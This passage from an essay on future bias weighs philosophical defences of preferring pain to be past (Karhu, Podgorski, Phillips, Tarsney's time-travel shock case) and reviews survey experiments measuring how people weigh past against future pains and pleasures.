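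These reactions suggest that we care about whether a pain comes later in our own lives, in what Karhu calls personal time, and not about whether it comes later in the history of the world. An A-theorist could object that if time really passes, nobody can travel backwards in it, so the examples are impossible. Podgorski replies that the reactions of people who think time travel is possible are still evidence of what we find important. Podgorski seems right about what our attitudes are, although those attitudes might be mistaken.

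If these arguments succeed, the fourth premise matters much less than Tarsney supposes. A-theorists could still say that time passes, but they could not use this to justify future bias. Like B-theorists, they would have to find another justification, explain why none is needed, or revise their attitudes. Tarsney's conclusion about the B-theory could still be true, but the need to revise our attitudes would not count against the B-theory in particular.

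### Other ways to defend the bias

Karhu looks for a justification in the relation between a person's present self and her past and future selves. Many philosophers think that psychological or physical continuity, rather than strict identity, gives someone a self-interested reason to care about a future person. This continuity involves her later mental states depending on her present ones. Karhu suggests that self-interested concern may follow this dependence only from present to future.

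Karhu supports this with two examples. In the first, you learn that you will be vaporised tonight and that, by pure chance, an exact duplicate will appear in your bed. This seems almost as bad as death. In the second, you learn that you are such a duplicate, and that the original was vaporised last night. The news would be disturbing, but he thinks it would not seem nearly as bad. We mind losing our connection to a future life much more than we mind having no connection to a past one.

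Karhu also offers an argument that does not assume future bias. Surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a new body, producing two people, Lefty and Righty. Before the operation, the original man has full self-interested reason to care about both. Karhu adds the principle that if we have this full concern for someone, we should give that person's self-interested reasons about as much weight as he should. Suppose that concern were equally strong towards the past and the future. Lefty should then care fully about the original man, and therefore about everyone the original man should care about, including Righty. So Lefty should mind Righty's pain about as much as his own, which seems absurd. Karhu concludes that concern is weaker towards the past. Someone could reject the principle, or deny that the original man has full concern for both people, and Karhu admits that both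 assumptions are open to dispute.

This defence would suit a B-theorist because it does not require time to pass. In its strictest form, it gives past pain no self-interested weight, so it would also support refusing the last shock. It would also explain why Parfit was time-neutral about his mother's suffering, since his present self is no more closely connected to her future than to her past. He imagined learning that she faced months of agony, and then that the agony was already over and she was dead, and he did not think the second report would relieve him.

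Podgorski accepts that the dependence runs in one direction but doubts that this is a reason to care more about one's future self. A teacher's beliefs shape her students' beliefs, and her own teachers shaped hers, but she has no reason to favour her students' welfare over her teachers'. A person's relation to her future self is much closer than a teacher's to her students, but Podgorski still finds no explanation of why we should care more about someone whose mental states we cause than about someone whose mental states cause ours.

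Some philosophers think the search for an explanation is a mistake. Karhu attributes versions of this view to Parfit, Heathwood, Hare and Dorsey, on which, if the A-theory is true, it is a basic fact of prudence that future pains matter more. Justification has to end somewhere, so this is a legitimate position. But it makes the passage of time less useful to the A-theorist. If she can treat the importance of the future as basic, it is unclear why a B-theorist can't do the same with pains that are later than now. Critics of the B-theorists say this would be as arbitrary as caring more about pains that happen here than elsewhere. But without an account of why passage matters, the A-theorist can appeal only to a stronger intuition.

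Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, argues that the bias is neither rational nor irrational. On this view, we can assess a preference as rational or irrational only if the person could adequately imagine both options. Suppose a magician offers you either a wonderful holiday in your past or a merely pleasant one in your future. To judge how enjoyable the past holiday would be, you have to imagine it from the inside, as happening now. To prefer the future holiday because the other is past, you also have to represent the past holiday as over. Phillips thinks that no coherent representation can do both.

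The weak point in Phillips's argument is the step from imagining an experience from the inside to representing it as happening now. A person can imagine what last year's toothache felt like while believing it is over, just as she can imagine how a room looks from the door while sitting by the window. Even if Phillips is right, the woman with the Predictors still has to answer them, and under EDT her answer depends on a weight that nobody could call rational or irrational.

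### What would have to change

Podgorski concludes that no strong argument shows future bias to be rationally required, so its defenders can at most show that it is permissible. Their success depends largely on whether a rational preference has to rest on a reason. If it does, and the difference between past and future provides none, then future bias is arbitrary. If Hume was right that a preference can be rational without a reason to support it, the bias may be permissible even though every attempt to justify it has failed. Tarsney's conclusion depends on this question, which his four premises do not settle.

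A critic could avoid the question by showing that the bias is self-defeating. Podgorski builds such an argument from Tarsney's case. A demon with a time machine replaces the Predictors, and the victim, Tim, will have had 10,000 shocks if he accepts the last one and 10,005 if he refuses. On the first day, the demon also offers to make the next three shocks painless if Tim will take two extra painful ones at the end. Tim accepts because all these shocks are still in the future. Days later, he refuses the last shock because the five it would have prevented are in the past.

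| | Painful shocks before the final choice | Painful shocks after it |
|---|---|---|
| Tim accepts the first offer and refuses the last shock | 10,002 | 2 |
| Tim rejects the first offer and accepts the last shock | 10,000 | 1 |

The second plan is better from both Tim's earlier and his later point of view. Unlike Dougherty's patient, he doesn't need to be averse to risk, and any past weight below 0.2 is enough to make him refuse. But it is controversial whether being open to exploitation makes someone irrational. People whose tastes change over time are also open to it, and Podgorski reports that Tarsney is sceptical of exploitation arguments for this reason.

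If Tarsney's conclusion is right, a B-theorist in Parfit's hospital should hope to be the patient with one hour of surgery ahead, and if she follows EDT she should also accept the last shock. Giving up the bias would also affect how people feel about their lives as a whole. Tarsney connected the bias with mortality in a 2021 interview. Suppose two people, now aged 20 and 80, will both live to 85 and enjoy every year equally. If past pleasures count for nothing, the younger has 65 good years to be glad of and the older has five. If past and future count equally, each has 85. Parfit thought that people without the bias would find ageing less depressing because they would have more to look back on as they had less to look forward to. But losing the bias would not comfort someone whose worst years came early, since at 80 she would mind them as much as if they were still ahead.

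## What people choose when past pain is at stake

In *Future bias in action*, Latham, Miller, Norton and Tarsney tested the fixed and flexible versions of the causal account by asking people to imagine being the Predictors' victim.

### Choosing and merely hoping

The researchers recruited 1,462 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded 719 who left questions unanswered or failed a comprehension check. This left 743 people, each randomly assigned one of eight versions of the story.

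In four versions, the reader chooses whether to accept the last shock, and a Predictor travels back in time to report the choice. In the other four, the Predictors have put her on one of two schedules at random, and she can only hope for the one with no shock still to come. Avoiding the future shock goes with either 100 extra past shocks or one. Some people said what they would choose or hope for, while others said which option was better.

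The two versions of the causal account predict different results. If evolution simply made people indifferent to the past, they should be just as biased when they choose as when they hope, because the shocks are past either way. If people discount only what they believe they cannot affect, they should be less biased when they choose. The table gives the percentage of future-biased answers, those that favoured avoiding the future shock.

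| Question | One extra past shock | 100 extra past shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Which choice is better? | 64.9% | 40.2% |
| Which would you choose? | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Which schedule is better? | 83.7% | 66.3% |
| Which schedule would you hope for? | 76.2% | 69.0% |

The average was 4.25 for choices and 5.07 for preferences, on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers mean more bias. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it supports the flexible version.

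The effect is clearest in people's judgements about which choice is better when 100 past shocks are at stake. Only 40.2 per cent thought it better to refuse the last shock, while 53.3 per cent favoured accepting it. Yet among those asked to predict their own choice, 60.0 per cent said they would refuse. The researchers suspect that many people see the appeal of less pain overall but still want to avoid the coming shock. Neither the 53.3 per cent nor the 60.0 per cent differs significantly from half, so the survey does not show that a majority gives either answer.

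People's predictions about themselves also hardly depended on the stakes. They were as likely to refuse a future shock when refusing meant 100 extra past shocks as when it meant one. Taken literally, refusing at a hundred to one implies that a past shock counts for less than a hundredth as much as a future one. But 10,100 shocks may not have seemed much worse than 10,000. Some answers are also hard to interpret. When only one past shock was at stake, 35.9 per cent said they would accept a future shock to avoid it, although a future-biased person would refuse and a time-neutral person would be indifferent. Only 3.9 per cent chose the midpoint.

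Dale Dorsey predicted in 2018 that causal access to the past "makes little difference". He thought few people would choose a short operation today to undo ten hours of surgery yesterday. He seems to have been wrong about which choice people consider better, but closer to the truth about what they expect to do. The share who would refuse the shock (60.0 per cent) is close to the share who hoped for the equivalent schedule (69.0 per cent), and with about 90 people in one group and 100 in the other, the difference could easily be chance. Kauppinen predicted the opposite, that our intuitions become time-neutral when we actually choose. That does not fit the results either, since a time-neutral person would accept one shock to prevent 100.

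Because of the time travel in this survey, CDT also recommends that anyone with a past weight above 0.01 accept the shock. Accepting it is therefore no sign that someone follows EDT. The survey does not test what people would do if their choice were only evidence of their past pain.

### What the remaining bias means

These results give some support to the causal justification of future bias. Someone who cares less about what she cannot affect can defend that policy, and she relaxes it when the past becomes relevant to a choice. The researchers conclude that the bias is at least partly "reasons-responsive", unlike a taste for one flavour of ice cream over another. Some people stop following a rule of thumb based on causation when past pain bears on a choice, so they seem to agree with Tarsney that the rule fails in such cases.

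But much of the bias remains. If our inability to affect the past were the whole explanation, everyone who took the story at face value should have accepted one shock to prevent 100. The researchers offer two possible reasons why so many did not. People have never been able to affect the past, so they may be unable to fully imagine doing so. Or the bias may have a second source, in which case our inability to affect the past would justify only part of it.

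The belief that time passes is the obvious candidate for a second source of future-bias, but the results of an experiment in *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* did not fit that explanation. Some people imagined being an astronaut who discovers that time really passes, and others one who discovers that it does not. They then said whether they would rather have a favourite or a disliked meal in the past or in the future, and how likely they thought it was that our own universe matched the story. People did give more future-biased answers when they imagined that time passes, which suggests that the feeling of passage may contribute even if the belief does not. That feeling is a weaker basis for the bias than an A-theorist would want, since a B-theorist can also have it and regard it as an illusion.

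### Are people who take both boxes more future-biased?

People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and people who discount past pain both seem to disregard the past, so we might expect them to be the same people. Greene, Latham, Miller and Nielsen looked for this connection in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (2024).

In the study's version of Newcomb's problem, a game show host offers the contestant $1,000. A machine has already predicted her answer, and she has $1 million in her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse. Taking the $1,000 corresponds to taking both boxes in the original problem. The same participants imagined waking up unable to remember whether they had already taken a pill that causes a spell of pain or, in another version, pleasure. They said whether they would rather have taken it already or still have it to take.

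The researchers excluded everyone who failed an attention or comprehension check, leaving 99 of 343 people in the first experiment and 92 of 320 in the second. In the first experiment, 84.8 per cent made the one-box choice, while 66.3 per cent made the two-box choice in the second. The second story added that the machine bases its prediction on information collected before the show, which makes backward causation less likely. The researchers also asked participants to work out the payoffs when the machine is wrong, not only when it is right. They think this change probably mattered more, because it made clear that the money is either already there or not. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had also explained how the prediction was made in a 1992 experiment, and 65 per cent of their participants still took one box. The 2024 researchers recruited from a different website for their second experiment,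 so they cannot be sure which change caused the swing.

They found no link with future bias in either experiment:

| | Two-boxers who were future-biased | One-boxers who were future-biased |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 6 of 15 (40.0%) | 30 of 84 (35.7%) |
| Second experiment | 23 of 61 (37.7%) | 13 of 31 (41.9%) |

Samples this small can rule out only a very strong link. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the first experiment is compatible with two-boxers being anywhere from 31 percentage points more likely than one-boxers to be future-biased to 22 points less likely. For the second, the range is from 17 points more likely to 25 points less. Even with the two experiments combined, a difference of about 15 points in either direction remains possible. The exclusions also add doubt, because the quarter or so of participants who passed every check may not reason like the rest.

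Still, there was little reason to expect a strong link, since a causal decision theorist can be time-neutral.

The experiments also tested whether two-boxers would regret what their choice revealed. Joyce's distinction between news and choice suggests that a two-boxer should still hope to learn that she took one box, because she would then probably be rich. Participants imagined waking up the next morning with no memory of their choice. In the second experiment, 56 of 61 two-boxers hoped to learn they had taken the $1,000. If people treat past pain in the same way, few of those who refuse the last shock on causal grounds will regret what their refusal indicates, even if they are time-neutral.

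### How little does past pain count?

Whether many real people would refuse the last shock because of their bias depends on how strong the bias is. Followers of EDT would refuse it only if they gave past pain a weight below about 0.01, or below about 0.1 in the version with ten extra shocks.

Greene, Latham and colleagues tested Parfit's ratio of ten to one, using meals instead of surgery, in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* (2021). An astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage wakes up and cannot remember how her food dispenser is programmed. Either it has already served her most disliked meal ten times, most recently yesterday, or it will serve it once, tomorrow. Of the 88 people who imagined being this astronaut, 62.5 per cent preferred the ten past meals, which implies a past weight below 0.1. If they felt the same about electric shocks, most of them would refuse the last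 shock in the version with ten extra ones.

The bias was much weaker for pleasures. Only 12.9 per cent preferred one favourite meal tomorrow to ten in the past. So in a version of Tarsney's case about pleasure, future bias would affect many people's choices only if the difference in past pleasure were smaller. Greene and colleagues also asked about another astronaut, Freddie, and 77.1 per cent preferred that he had already had the ten disliked meals. This counts against the suggestion that people are future-biased only about their own experiences, which some critics have used to argue that the bias is arbitrary.

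In *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future*, Lee, Hoerl and colleagues (2020) found a much milder bias. They asked adults whether they would rather be someone who had a painful injection or dental procedure yesterday or someone who would have the same one tomorrow. All 38 adults with usable answers chose yesterday. But people typically gave up this preference as soon as the past pain was greater than the future pain, so for many of them the bias seems to matter little unless the two pains are equal.

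### Pain that people will remember

Memory is one possible reason for the difference. The people in the injection stories had no amnesia, so choosing more past pain also meant choosing more bad memories. The same research group tested this in 2022 by asking adults to choose between ten painful events in the past and one in the future. As Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, most people hoped for the ten past events if they would never remember them, but they had no clear preference if their memories were about to return.

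This complicates the shock survey because the victim keeps her memories. An absolutely future-biased person might accept the last shock to avoid having worse memories later. But memory does not easily explain why people were less biased when choosing than when hoping, since the victim keeps her memories in both cases.

Shardlow and colleagues measured the importance of memory more directly by comparing one hour of painful treatment that a patient will remember with ten hours that she will never remember. When both treatments were in the future, only 14 per cent of people hoped to hear that they would have the ten forgotten hours. When both were in the past, 41 per cent hoped to hear that they had had them. The length of the pain mattered less once it was over, as we would expect from future bias. But people may also have been trying to avoid a longer period of dread before the treatment,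 which they can do only if the treatment is still to come.

In a second experiment, 89 people considered only past treatments and could say that they had no preference. Forty-two preferred the remembered hour, 29 preferred the ten forgotten hours and 18 were indifferent. The researchers then asked how much longer the preferred treatment would have to be for people to change their minds. Most of the 29 who preferred the ten forgotten hours had switched by 25 hours, but about a quarter of them did not switch even at 100. Those who did not switch look most like absolutely future-biased people, and they were only about 8 per cent of the whole sample.

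That is far fewer than the 60 per cent who said they would refuse the last shock, probably because many people in the shock survey were comparing two enormous totals that seemed much the same, rather than weighing 100 separate pains against one. The 8 per cent figure is uncertain too. Ten of the 29 who preferred the forgotten hours said that pain they could not remember had in some sense not happened to them, so they were discounting it because it was forgotten rather than because it was past. For people like these, the amnesia in Parfit's hospital case is itself a reason to care less about the ten hours.

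### Preferences and prices

An older way to measure attitudes to the past is to ask people to price an experience. In 2008 Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked people how much they should receive for boring data entry. Those who imagined doing the work in the future asked for 60 per cent more than those who imagined having already done it. If these prices measured future bias, the past weight would be about 0.63, far too high for anyone to refuse the last shock.

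Psychologists call this difference in price the temporal value asymmetry, though Tarsney uses the same phrase for future bias. Many explanations of future bias assume that we prefer pains to be past because we think past pains are less bad. Christoph Hoerl has questioned this assumption. When the same people priced both past and future work, the price difference disappeared, which suggests that they saw no justification for it. By contrast, people seem to think it makes sense to want pain behind them. The shock survey supports Hoerl's point when the stakes are equal, but at a hundred to one, people were less willing to call the biased option better than to say they would choose or hope for it.

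Caruso, Latham and Miller, in *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, looked for other evidence that the two are connected. Earlier studies had found that people priced past and future work differently only when the work was their own, whereas future bias also applied to other people's experiences. The researchers suspected that participants had found it hard to imagine being a stranger, so they asked some people to picture the events in detail. This made no clear difference to future bias. In the experiment on pay, with 856 people, they found no significant difference between past and future work, whether it was the participant's own, a friend's or a stranger's. In 2022, another group had already failed to replicate the original result.

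Future bias and the tendency to value past events less also seem to develop at different ages. Lee and colleagues found that even four- and five-year-olds wanted their own pain in the past, while another study found that children did not value past and future events differently until they were nine or ten. If future bias resulted only from valuing past events less, it should not appear earlier or more reliably than that difference in valuation.

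Hoerl suggests that what researchers call future bias may have several sources, including relief that something is over. Caruso and colleagues point out that relief could explain why the bias is stronger for bad experiences, since people aren't relieved that a pleasure has ended. If so, describing one person's preferences might require separate values of the past weight w for pains and pleasures. Tarsney's case depends only on the value for pains.
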